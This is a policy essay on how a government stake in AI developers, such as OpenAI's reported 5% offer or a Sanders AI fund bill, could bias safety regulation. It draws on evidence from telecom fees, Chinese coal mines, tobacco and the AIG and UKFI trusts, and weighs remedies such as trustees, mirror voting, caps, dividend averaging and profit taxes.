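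The study's main limitation as evidence about public stakes is that the regulator and the facility's owner usually belonged to different governments. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while the EPA and state agencies enforced the law. The EPA gains nothing when a city saves money on its water supply. The study therefore shows that public bodies are hard to regulate, but it provides little evidence about whether regulators protect their own government's income.

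State-owned facilities are a closer test of how a government regulates what it owns, because state agencies do most of the routine enforcement. The study did not find the higher rate of ordinary air violations among these facilities, but they included only 23 power plants and 84 hospitals. The federal government's record with its own property is worse. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst called the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country.

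Much of this would not apply to an AI company with a public shareholder. Its managers would still work for profit, could raise prices without asking a city council, and would lose customers to competitors if a scandal damaged its reputation. Fines would still deter the private shareholders, who would bear 95% of the cost if the government owned 5% of the company. Regulators could still find it hard to threaten closure if the armed forces came to depend on one developer's models, but this would be true whether or not the government owned any shares.

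### Telephone fees in the European Union

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied governments that owned part of a company their national regulator supervised. When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, each had a dominant operator that the state owned or had once owned. New companies had to pay this operator a fee for every call they passed to its network. A high fee protected the operator's profits and made it harder for others to compete. EU law required fees to reflect costs, but gave national regulators wide discretion over what counted as a cost.

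The study covered 15 countries from 1997 to 2003, with 101 yearly observations. The state's share of the operator ranged from 0% in Britain to 100% in Luxembourg, and averaged 41%. Edwards and Waverman scored each regulator on 12 formal features, most of them protections against political influence, such as fixed terms for its leaders, funding from industry fees, and a role for parliament in appointments. The average score was about 6.5.

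The average fee was 1.07 eurocents a minute. In the simplest version of the analysis, it was about half a eurocent higher where the state owned the whole operator than where it owned none. A second version let the effect of ownership depend on the regulator's independence. If *a* is the state's share and *E* is the regulator's score, the estimated increase in the fee is

*a* × (1.757 − 0.199*E*)

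| Regulator's score (*E*) | State owns 5% | State owns 50% | State owns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 eurocents | 0.48 eurocents | 0.96 eurocents |
| 6.5 (about average) | 0.02 eurocents | 0.23 eurocents | 0.46 eurocents |
| 9 | None | None | None |

A regulator with two or three more protections than average would thus have removed the whole advantage of a fully state-owned operator. Where the operator was entirely private, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee. This is consistent with governments protecting their investments, since they had no stake in those operators. These results are the best statistical evidence that separation rules can work, although they concern a price rather than a safety decision.

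Edwards and Waverman suspected that their first estimates understated the benefit of formal protections, because countries with weak traditions of independence might adopt more of them. Their corrected estimates suggested that one extra protection could nearly remove the advantage. But the correction relied on a ranking they built from the same scores, so it is less convincing than one based on outside information. The scores also don't measure informal independence. Britain's score was slightly below average, although most experts considered its telecoms regulator the most independent in the EU.

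Fifteen countries are a small sample, and the 101 observations contain less information than 101 independent ones would, because fees and ownership often stayed the same from one year to the next. When the researchers used only the first and last years, they got similar but less certain results. The data varied too little within each country for them to reliably separate the effect of ownership from other lasting national differences. An earlier study by Bauer, which they discuss, also found higher fees under state ownership but no benefit from independence. It had only 15 observations, all from 2000, so it is weak evidence against their results.

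The 5% column in the table is based on the assumption that each additional share has the same effect. The researchers also tried a version that only distinguished governments with at least half of the operator from those with less. It fitted the data almost as well, accounting for 33% of the variation in fees compared with 35%. The results therefore don't show whether a government's influence grows steadily with its stake or appears only at around half, in which case a 5% stake would have no effect.

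By 2003 the sample included several governments with minority stakes, such as Germany (43%) and the Netherlands (19%). But these governments had recently held much larger stakes, and their operators had grown out of state monopolies. Their ministries had long-standing relationships with the companies and sometimes planned to sell more shares, which gave them an extra reason to keep profits high. A government that bought 5% of an AI developer would not have that history with the company.

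### Coal-mine deaths in China

In 1998 China's central government handed both the management and the safety supervision of its most important state coal mines to the provinces, and in 2001 it took back the supervision. The working paper *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) used these changes to study coal mine deaths in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005.

| Period | Who managed the mines | Who supervised safety |
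|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Central government | Central government |
| 1998–2000 | Provinces | Provinces |
| 2001–2005 | Provinces | Central government |

The death rate averaged 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal over the whole period, and it rose by about half that amount while the provinces both owned the mines and regulated their safety. The provinces also received the mines' taxes in those years, so their governments gained when the mines produced more. Jia and Nie also emphasised corruption. Officials could let managers use cheap, dangerous methods in return for money or shares, and then help to hide the accidents. After 81 miners died in a flooded mine in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the owner conceal the accident. Investigators later found that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes.

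The rise in deaths alone is fairly weak evidence, because the reform took effect everywhere at once and anything else that changed in China in 1998 could have contributed. A comparison between provinces is more convincing. Each province had a deputy governor in charge of industrial safety, and 43% of these deputies had been born in the province they served. Jia and Nie reasoned that locally born officials would have the contacts and trust needed for a secret deal. Between 1998 and 2000, the death rate was about twice as high in provinces with a locally born deputy governor. They found no significant difference before 1998 or after 2000.

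Jia and Nie's result held when they left out one province with an exceptionally high death rate in 1998. Their figures for the number of accidents were less complete, and the results from them were inconclusive. Some provinces may also have hidden deaths, but this was easiest while they supervised themselves, so the true rise in the death rate was probably larger than the recorded one. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), describes the link between provincial control and the death rate as a correlation.

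The state owned these mines throughout, so the study does not compare public with private ownership. Before 1998 the central government had both managed and supervised the mines, with fewer deaths, so it was not always deadly for one government to do both jobs. The danger seems to have come from giving both jobs to officials who were close to the mines and gained directly from their output.

The 2001 reform was a separation rule under which the provinces still managed the mines but no longer supervised them. The main findings also held when Jia and Nie looked only at 1998 to 2005, though the effects were generally somewhat smaller than for 1995 to 2000. This suggests that moving supervision away from the provinces saved lives, even though the managers kept their financial interest. The new safety agency may also have been better run than the provincial supervisors, and the study cannot separate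 that effect from the benefit of moving supervision.

State ownership by itself did not make Chinese mines more dangerous. In 2000, major state mines had 1.9 deaths per million tonnes, compared with 4.4 at local state mines and 17.1 at township and village mines (China Labour Bulletin, 2001). Differences in size and equipment could explain much of this gap, so the figures do not show that state ownership made mines safer.

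### American reactors that changed owners

When several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in various safety measures at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales at the reactors that were sold, which also generated more electricity.

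The sales are an imperfect test of public ownership because private investors owned most of the sellers, which were "public utilities" only in the American sense of companies that serve the public at regulated prices. Price regulation also ended with the sales, so either new managers or new incentives could have caused the improvement. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing in a competitive market, which gives its owner a reason to prevent ordinary faults.

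Hausman's result shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a plant less safe. That weakens the argument that a government should buy stakes in AI companies to make them more careful. But the result applies best to faults that interrupt sales. An AI developer can often keep selling a model with a dangerous flaw, and may lose money only if somebody exploits it.

### State-owned tobacco companies

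Tobacco creates an unusually direct conflict of interest, because almost any successful health policy reduces sales. American states face this conflict because they receive settlement payments from manufacturers, while many other governments own shares in them. In 2023, 18 governments controlled at least 10% of a tobacco company, and 11 of them held a majority, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). *Smoking cessation* (Murphy and Crossley, 2019) points out that China and Japan are both parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires them to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

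Japan's 1984 law on the tobacco business aims for healthy growth of the industry and stable government revenue. The finance ministry oversees Japan Tobacco, the former state monopoly. When countries began negotiating the tobacco treaty, Japan sent mainly health officials, but by the sixth round its 20-member delegation had as many people from the finance ministry as from the health ministry, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* (2010).

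*Conveying misinformation* notes that in 2011 the law still required the state to keep at least half of Japan Tobacco's shares. The state now owns about a third, but giving up its majority did not quickly make Japan a strict regulator. *Trends and Determinants of Cigarette Tax Increases in Japan* (2022) found that cigarettes in Japan were still the second-cheapest among the 38 OECD countries, at around a quarter of the price in New Zealand. The size of the stake may never have been the main obstacle to stricter regulation, since the finance ministry kept its role and smokers in the ruling party had their own parliamentary group.

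China's state monopoly is the largest cigarette maker in the world. It provided about 7% of government revenue, according to Cairney (2014). A fund under the Sanders bill might pay out an amount equal to roughly the same share of federal revenue. The Examination reported that cigarette sales rose between 2018 and 2023 in China, Egypt and Laos, which all had state-owned manufacturers, while global sales fell. But income and population also affect cigarette sales, and three countries chosen because their sales rose are not enough to establish the effect of state ownership in general.

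In the former Soviet Union, by contrast, several countries privatised their tobacco monopolies in the 1990s without effective health laws, and smoking increased sharply. Private owners were better at selling cigarettes than the state had been. An inefficient state monopoly may therefore be less harmful to health than an efficient, unregulated private company.

Broader comparisons have not settled whether state ownership affects regulation. The business ethicist Daniel Malan contributed to a report that found no clear difference in health policies between countries with and without significant state ownership of tobacco companies, according to PR Newswire's *Conflicts Among State-Owned Global Tobacco Companies and Governments Impede Tobacco Control Efforts*. He presented his study at an industry conference, according to Tobacco Reporter's *The Contortionists*. Such a simple comparison could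 easily miss an effect, because countries also differ in wealth and political systems. *Democracy, gender equality, advanced civil rights, economic welfare* (2026) links both democracy and economic welfare to success in tobacco control.

*Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) analysed tobacco policy in 193 countries, adjusting for national income, state capacity and earlier policies. It found that countries which had belonged to the WHO's tobacco control treaty for longer were more likely to ban smoking in pubs and offices and to require picture warnings, but not more likely to have high tobacco taxes. The study did not include state ownership as a variable, although adding it would be a fairly simple way to test its effect. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (2024) compared 30 countries and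 found weaker tobacco control where the industry had more influence on government, but private companies can have such influence too.

A government's minority stake in a company can matter because of the officials who sit on the board, as well as the money the government earns. Bangladesh's government owns a minority of British American Tobacco Bangladesh, and serving senior officials from the industry, agriculture and finance ministries have sat on its board. In interviews for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* (2022), a think-tank employee said that directors become responsible for developing the company. Other interviewees mentioned directors' fees and the company's favourable tax treatment. The interviews cannot prove that the board seats caused that treatment, but officials' fees and sense of loyalty do not depend on the size of the government's stake.

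Selling a stake can also weaken regulation. Ethiopia sold 71% of its tobacco company to Japan Tobacco's international arm in 2016 and 2017. The contract promised that the government would consult the company on new tobacco laws and let it keep its monopoly until 2025, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* (2023). Buyers will pay more for a company if they expect lenient regulation. A government that planned to sell its AI shares would have the same reason to make promises about future safety rules.

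### Estimating the effect of a small AI stake

These studies mostly concern public operators or companies in which the state had a majority, while the reported OpenAI offer was for 5%. The decision rule in the opening discussion assumed that a government's bias grows in proportion to its share. The European telephone data are consistent with that assumption, and at an average level of independence they would imply that a 5% stake raised fees by about 2%. But the data are also consistent with a stake below half having no effect. Neither interpretation accounts for directors' fees, personal loyalties or a president's pride in an investment, which could make a small stake matter more than its value suggests.

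Governments also tend to keep shares in companies they consider important to the nation, and might protect those companies even without owning them. Studying the same regulator before and after the government buys shares would help separate the effect of ownership from that of a company's importance, but the results could still be misleading if companies offered shares just when they expected trouble with a regulator.

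The results for telephone fees may not apply directly to safety. Setting a high fee does a little harm to competitors and customers, while ignoring a dangerous product may cause deaths and end the regulator's career, which could make officials more careful about safety than about prices. But a safety risk, unlike a fee, may stay hidden for years, so a biased safety decision is easier to defend. The Chinese mining study is the only one here that directly links how government roles are arranged to deaths, and corruption was a large part of its explanation.

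None of the studies measures catastrophes, which are too rare to compare. Suppose private companies average one disaster per 1,000 years of operation, and companies with a public stake average two. A researcher who followed 100 companies of each kind for ten years would expect one disaster in the private group and two in the other, but there would be about a 39% chance that the group with public stakes had no more disasters than the private group. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, it would take centuries to detect even a doubling of the risk this way.

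Researchers therefore have to use more common events, such as violations, fines and delays in enforcement. These measures can mislead, as the low reported injury rate in American offshore drilling probably did before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In AI, a regulator that was lenient with a company might also record fewer violations, making the company look safer.

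## Rules that could separate an AI fund from the AI regulator

A government that takes a stake in AI companies needs rules from the start that separate its fund from its regulator, because a lenient regulator can look successful for years before there is evidence of harm. Some rules protect the officials who make safety decisions, while others reduce how much public money depends on those decisions.

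### The regulator's leaders and budget

If a regulator's leaders serve fixed terms, as they do at the French and Japanese nuclear authorities, a minister cannot simply replace them for delaying a profitable model. A separate budget makes it harder for a finance ministry to punish the regulator for strict inspections by cutting its funding. The money could come from AI developers, preferably through a fixed yearly fee on every developer above a certain size, so that the regulator would not lose income by taking a popular model off the market.

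These protections leave the government as dependent on the money as before. Ministers who cannot dismiss a regulator can still ask the legislature to narrow its powers, as Norway's parliament narrowed those of the Council on Ethics. A president may dismiss officials despite their fixed terms, as President Trump did at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Formal protections seem to have worked for European telephone regulators, but those regulators enforced EU law, which their governments could not repeal alone.

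### Contact between the fund and the regulator

A contact ban would forbid fund managers from discussing safety decisions with the regulator's staff, so they could not ask for leniency or learn of an order in advance. A fund that knew a recall was coming could sell its shares to private investors before the price fell, and would want the regulator to delay the recall until the sale was finished.

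Even under a ban on communication between the fund and the regulator, the regulator could read the fund's value in a newspaper and know what the government stood to lose. A minister who oversees both bodies could also carry messages between them. A complete ban would also weaken safety, because the fund's appointed directors may see a worrying test result before the regulator does. The rule should therefore let the fund send written safety warnings, without advice on how to respond.

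Existing rules mostly restrict which jobs officials can take rather than who they can talk to. Japan, for example, limits nuclear inspectors' return to ministries that promote nuclear power. UK Government Investments (UKGI), a Treasury-owned company that looks after the British state's shareholdings, has broader guidance for its staff. UKGI (2023) lists five roles that a government can have towards a public body: customer, policy setter, funder, regulator and owner. Where these roles involve complex or significant trade-offs, it recommends separate, dedicated staff for them. Those staff can still answer to the same minister.

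Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill has no rule on contact with safety regulators. It requires the fund's commission to consult the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes the federal workplace safety agency. Because the bill also covers makers of advanced robots, the secretary could advise on managing shares in a robot maker while overseeing the inspectors who check whether its robots injure workers.

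### Independent trustees

A government can also give its shares to trustees, who vote them on the public's behalf. The United States did this with AIG, then the world's largest insurer. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to prevent its collapse. In return, AIG had to give shares equal to about 77.9% of the company to a trust for the benefit of the Treasury.

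The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) says the bank gave up control of the votes in AIG to avoid a possible conflict with its supervisory and monetary policy work. Three trustees, each paid $100,000 a year, cast the votes instead. They could not work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, or have a parent, spouse or child who did. They could not join AIG's board, or elect to it anyone who had been a senior official of the New York Fed or the Treasury in the previous year.

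The New York Fed still had considerable influence over the trustees. It chose them after consulting the Treasury, and could remove any it reasonably judged to be untrustworthy or neglectful of their duties. The trustees needed its approval to sell any shares, and it controlled their defence if anyone sued them. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* called them fully independent, which was a slight overstatement.

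The trustees' goal would be a bigger problem for an AI fund. The AIG trustees Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009) told Congress, in *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*, that they had to vote in the Treasury's best interests and with a view to maximising the value of the shares. AI trustees with the same duty would have good reason to oppose a costly safety order. The AIG trust separated the votes from a supervisor, but it did not reduce what the Treasury stood to lose if the shares fell. It also lasted only until January 2011, when the shares passed to the Treasury itself. That is too short a period, at a company being rescued, to show whether such a trust protects a regulator.

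Britain's version, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), lasted longer. The Treasury created and owned this company, which it set up in 2008 to manage its shares in the banks it had rescued and keep ministers out of their daily business. *Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the government had still interfered in Lloyds and especially in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), sometimes directly and sometimes, it appeared, through UKFI. The commission warned that people would increasingly see UKFI as "a fig leaf to disguise the reality of direct Government control". It thought that more formal independence was very unlikely to end the interference, and wanted the Treasury to take back UKFI's work.

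UK Financial Investments managed the state's shares in both RBS and Lloyds, but Lloyds faced far less political interference. The state owned a larger share of RBS, and bankers' pay there drew much more public attention. Since the structure was the same for both banks, political attention probably mattered more. A leading AI developer would attract at least as much attention as RBS.

But the commission was describing interference in the banks' business, not in their regulation. Britain's financial regulator was a separate body, and in February 2013 it fined RBS £87.5 million for its part in manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The state owned about four-fifths of the bank at the time. The fine was small compared with the roughly £45 billion the government had put into RBS, so it shows that a separate regulator will penalise a state-owned company, but not that it will do so when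 the penalty would cost the public a lot.

The government kept UKFI open for almost five more years. In March 2018 its staff and work moved to UKGI, which also belongs to the Treasury.

### What international standards require

In 2008, the 26 founding members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds wrote the *Santiago Principles*, a code of conduct for sovereign wealth funds with 24 principles. According to Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Efforts to Regulate Sovereign Wealth Funds (SWF)*, five principles cover a fund's legal basis, objectives and fit with economic policy, twelve cover its institutions and management, and seven cover its investments and risks.

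Under the principles, a government should let a fund's managers work independently. Principle 20 adds that a fund should not exploit privileged government information when it competes with private investors, which would rule out selling shares because of a regulator's private warning. But the principles include little about protecting a regulator from a fund. Their drafters mainly wanted to reassure countries that were receiving investment from foreign governments.

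Nobody enforces the principles, which members of the forum apply voluntarily and subject to local law. Global SWF, a research firm that follows state-owned investors, argues in its *Call for Action* that the principles have become increasingly inadequate as geopolitical tensions have grown and funds have bought more private assets.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised in 2024) advises governments to keep ownership clearly separate from other functions that influence a company's market, particularly regulation and policy-making. It also advises them not to exempt state-owned companies from the enforcement of laws, which would include safety laws.

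These guidelines are not binding either. An OECD working party reviews individual countries and will next report in 2029 on how well governments follow the guidelines. The guidelines apply only to companies that a state controls, and it is unclear whether companies under the Sanders bill would qualify. The fund would have exactly half of the votes and half of the directors, just short of a majority. But the OECD counts some veto rights as control and decides borderline cases individually, so the fund's power to block decisions might count as control.

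A separation rule for an American AI fund would therefore need to be in a statute. The statute should also say who can sue when an official breaks the rule, because a conflict of interest inside government often has no obvious victim to bring a case.

### Passive stakes and ownership caps

A passive stake keeps ministers out of the company's management but leaves the government's financial interest unchanged. Kalash also wanted the government to keep the stake out of any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI.

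Even a passive stake can favor managers. The US government has promised to vote its Intel shares with the board on most matters, which helps managers defeat other shareholders. Under mirror voting, a fund instead casts its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they split 60% to 40% on a proposal to publish safety tests, so does the fund.

A passive owner also gives up the information that a board seat would provide. Kalash suggested that a state which supplies money or computing power could negotiate access rights and place safety documents in escrow with an outside party, which would release them under agreed conditions. Such a contract would help the regulator without giving the government more shares.

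A cap on the government's share of each company reduces the financial interest itself. Norway's global fund, for example, may not own more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. In the opening example of a delayed model, a 10% stake would raise the expected harm needed to justify a delay from $8 billion to $8.6 billion if officials counted each public dollar twice. The model's expected harm is $10 billion, so the regulator would still delay it. The cap would do less to protect a licensing law or a general pause, because a government with 10% of every developer would lose money on all of them at once.

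Capping each company's share of the fund may also be worthwhile. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, value the chipmaker Nvidia at $5 trillion. A half stake would be worth $2.5 trillion, more than a third of the $7 trillion that Senator Bernie Sanders expects his fund to hold. If an export control cut Nvidia's value by 10% for a year, each resident's payment could fall by about $37, several times the effect of a similar fall at OpenAI. But under a 10% cap, a fund that owned only AI companies would need at least ten of them and would have to keep selling shares in the most successful.

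### Swapping AI shares for a world index

A fund could also sell its AI shares and buy a small stake in every large listed company. Norway's global fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, invests this way and owns around 1.5% of a typical listed company. A $7 trillion fund with the same mix would own about 5%.

A complete swap would therefore cut the government's share of each AI company under the Sanders bill from 50% to about 5%, the size of OpenAI's offer. AI would also become a fairly small part of the payout, although every world index includes the largest technology companies.

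Selling the shares would be the hard part. The Sanders fund would be worth more than three times as much as Norway's, and such large sales would push prices down. The sales could take many years, and the government would need a fixed, public timetable to stop officials from timing them around safety orders. AIG's trustees had more freedom, because their agreement required them to sell in whatever way maximised value. The much smaller stake that OpenAI offered would be easier to sell once the company was listed on a stock market.

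Supporters of a public stake may not want a swap, because the fund would give up future gains it was supposed to share with the public.

### A payout rule that smooths the dividend

A fund that keeps its AI shares can still protect its citizen dividend from sudden changes by basing the dividend on the fund's average value over several years, as Alaska does for its yearly draw. Suppose a fund pays each resident $1,000 a year, for a total of 5% of the fund's value. On the first day of the fund's year, a regulator stops the sale of the most capable models. AI shares fall by 30% and stay there, while the fund's other investments keep their value.

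| Year after the order | Only AI, one-year rule | Only AI, five-year average | 10% in AI, one-year rule | 10% in AI, five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $940 | $970 | $994 |
| 2 | $700 | $880 | $970 | $988 |
| 3 | $700 | $820 | $970 | $982 |
| 4 | $700 | $760 | $970 | $976 |
| 5 | $700 | $700 | $970 | $970 |

In the first year, a family of four would lose $1,200 under the one-year rule and $240 under the five-year average. If the fund had only 10% of its money in AI, those losses would be $120 and $24. Diversification reduces the loss permanently. Averaging gives the regulator time to explain the order and the company time to fix its models, but if the shares never recover, the payment ends up as low as it would under the one-year rule.

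The Sanders bill bases the payment on a one-year average of month-end values, so the effect of an order on that year's payment depends on its date. An order on the first day of the year would reduce each resident's payment by $300, but one issued just before the last month-end would reduce it by only $25, because it would affect one value out of twelve. Officials who cared about the current year's payment would have a reason to ask the regulator to wait. With a five-year average of month-end values, the reductions would be $60 and $5.

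A fund that uses a long average also needs a cash reserve. In the first year after the fall, an AI-only fund would pay $940 per resident, which is 6.7% of its reduced value instead of 5%. If it relied on dividends from AI companies, those might shrink after the order too. The Norwegian Government deals with this by withdrawing less in normal years so that it can spend more in a downturn.

The Sanders bill would give the Treasury Secretary another way to smooth payments, because at least once a year he would estimate the value of shares without a market price. He could delay recognising a loss or accept a generous estimate. An independent valuer would prevent this.

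Politicians can change or ignore any formula, as Alaska's have done. Averaging also doesn't hide a fall in the fund's total value. If the Sanders fund lost 30%, newspapers would report a public loss of $2.1 trillion, even if the next payment hardly changed.

### Exclusion by an independent body

If ministers decide whether a public fund sells its shares in a reckless company, they may keep the shares for the money. An independent body would have no budget to balance, so it would have less reason to keep them. Norway had nearly this arrangement until 2025, when its parliament suspended new exclusions of companies from its sovereign wealth fund.

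An American law could make the body's decisions binding, but Congress could change that law. A fund that owned half of a company's shares could not sell them quickly, and the buyers might care less about safety than the fund.

Publishing the body's findings might do more good than the sales. If the body found that a developer had ignored a serious danger, the law could require the safety regulator to reply in public within, say, 60 days, even if the regulator disagreed with the finding.

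### Taxing AI companies instead

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would rather the government not have this conflict of interest at all. They expect public ownership to encourage the government to remove regulations and suppress competition, and think fund managers would support Nvidia's chip sales as eagerly as its private investors do. They suggest raising the money by taxing data centres' energy use or the tokens that AI models process. They also want governments to influence the industry by developing public AI models that private companies would have to match or beat, and cite the Swiss model Apertus as an early example.

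A tax also gives the state an interest in AI profits. With the existing 21% tax and a 50% stake, the federal government would lose $60.50 for every $100 of profit that a safety order cost a company. If Congress replaced the stake with a higher profits tax that raised the same money, the rate would have to be 60.5%, and the government would lose the same amount.

Norway's tax on Equinor's production profits gives the state about five times as large an interest in those profits as its shares do. Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and they use this as a warning against public shareholdings. If dependence on oil did slow Norway's climate policy, most of that dependence came from the tax rather than its shares.

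A tax has some advantages over public ownership. It has no share price, so nobody sees a public asset lose billions on the day of a safety order. It treats competing developers alike and puts no officials on their boards. A company that makes no profit pays no profits tax, so the government has no immediate income from that company to protect. These advantages shrink if the tax pays for a separate dividend, because households could then see what a safety order cost them.

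The choice of tax also affects how much a regulator's decisions would change the fund's income. If the regulator withdrew one dangerous model and the company ran another on the same computers, an energy tax would bring in about as much as before. A token tax would do so only if customers used the replacement just as heavily. A limit on computing power would reduce the income from both taxes, but would have less effect on the income from a broad tax, such as one on all capital gains.

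Public AI models would create a different conflict of interest, because the government would have to inspect its own product. American regulators were reluctant to fine public power plants and hospitals, even though those mostly belonged to a different level of government.

### Control against financial interest

The table compares these arrangements, assuming that shareholders own all of a company's profit after tax.

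| Arrangement | Government's loss if a company's profit falls by $100 | Government's influence as an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Existing 21% tax only | $21.00 | None |
| 5% passive stake | $24.95 | None |
| 50% passive stake | $60.50 | None |
| 50% voting stake | $60.50 | Can block shareholder proposals and choose half of the board |
| $7 trillion fund in a world index | About $25 | About 5% of the votes |
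| Profits tax that raises as much as a 50% stake | $60.50 | None |

A large passive stake is the worst of these for safety. The government has as much to lose as with a voting stake, but cannot use votes to press for caution. A higher profits tax would give taxpayers the same income without giving ministers a share price to protect.

A voting stake gives the public some power over dangerous plans, but the same politicians are then responsible for both the owner and the regulator. If the fund's directors have approved a release, a later recall would embarrass the people who appointed them. The regulator may also check less carefully because it assumes the directors have already asked the difficult questions. Diversifying reduces the fund's financial interest but also gives up most of its votes.

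The choice depends largely on whether a strong safety regulator exists. If one does, the government should diversify its holdings or use a broad tax, because shareholder votes add little to what the regulator can already order. Without one, votes may be the only public check on a company, which makes the government's financial interest easier to justify. The United States is currently closer to having no such regulator.

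### OpenAI's offer and the Sanders bill

OpenAI's reported offer would give the government only a weak financial interest, since a 5% stake adds about $4 to what the government loses when the company's profit falls by $100. Published reports do not say whether the shares would carry votes. The fund itself would probably have little effect on safety decisions if it used mirror voting, had a manager outside the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and gradually moved its holdings into a world index.

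The negotiations are a greater risk, because the usual separation rules take effect only once a fund exists. Some of the officials who reportedly heard OpenAI's pitch were already involved in decisions about AI releases, and a company can offer shares while it waits for permission to launch a model. Congress could bar anyone who negotiates a public stake from safety decisions about that company or its competitors until the talks are over.

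To prevent personal conflicts of interest, the Sanders bill limits what commissioners can own and where they can work. It does much less to protect the regulator, partly because the commission would sit inside the Treasury. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill lists both public safety and financial solvency among the commission's goals, but the bill does not rank them, so the commissioners would have to decide how much money a safer release was worth.

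The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. That protects taxpayers, but it could put more pressure on the regulator. If a safety order threatened to bankrupt a company the public half owned, and the fund could not help, relaxing the order might be the cheapest way for the government to save its shares.

Congress could fix several of these problems without changing the bill's purpose by moving the commission out of the Treasury, restricting its contact with safety regulators, and basing dividends on a five-year average, backed by a cash reserve. None of these changes would reduce the 50% financial interest. Swapping the shares for a world index would reduce it, but would also give up the votes that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says would let the public block harmful decisions. Supporters who want to keep those votes would need a separate law to create a strong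 safety regulator.
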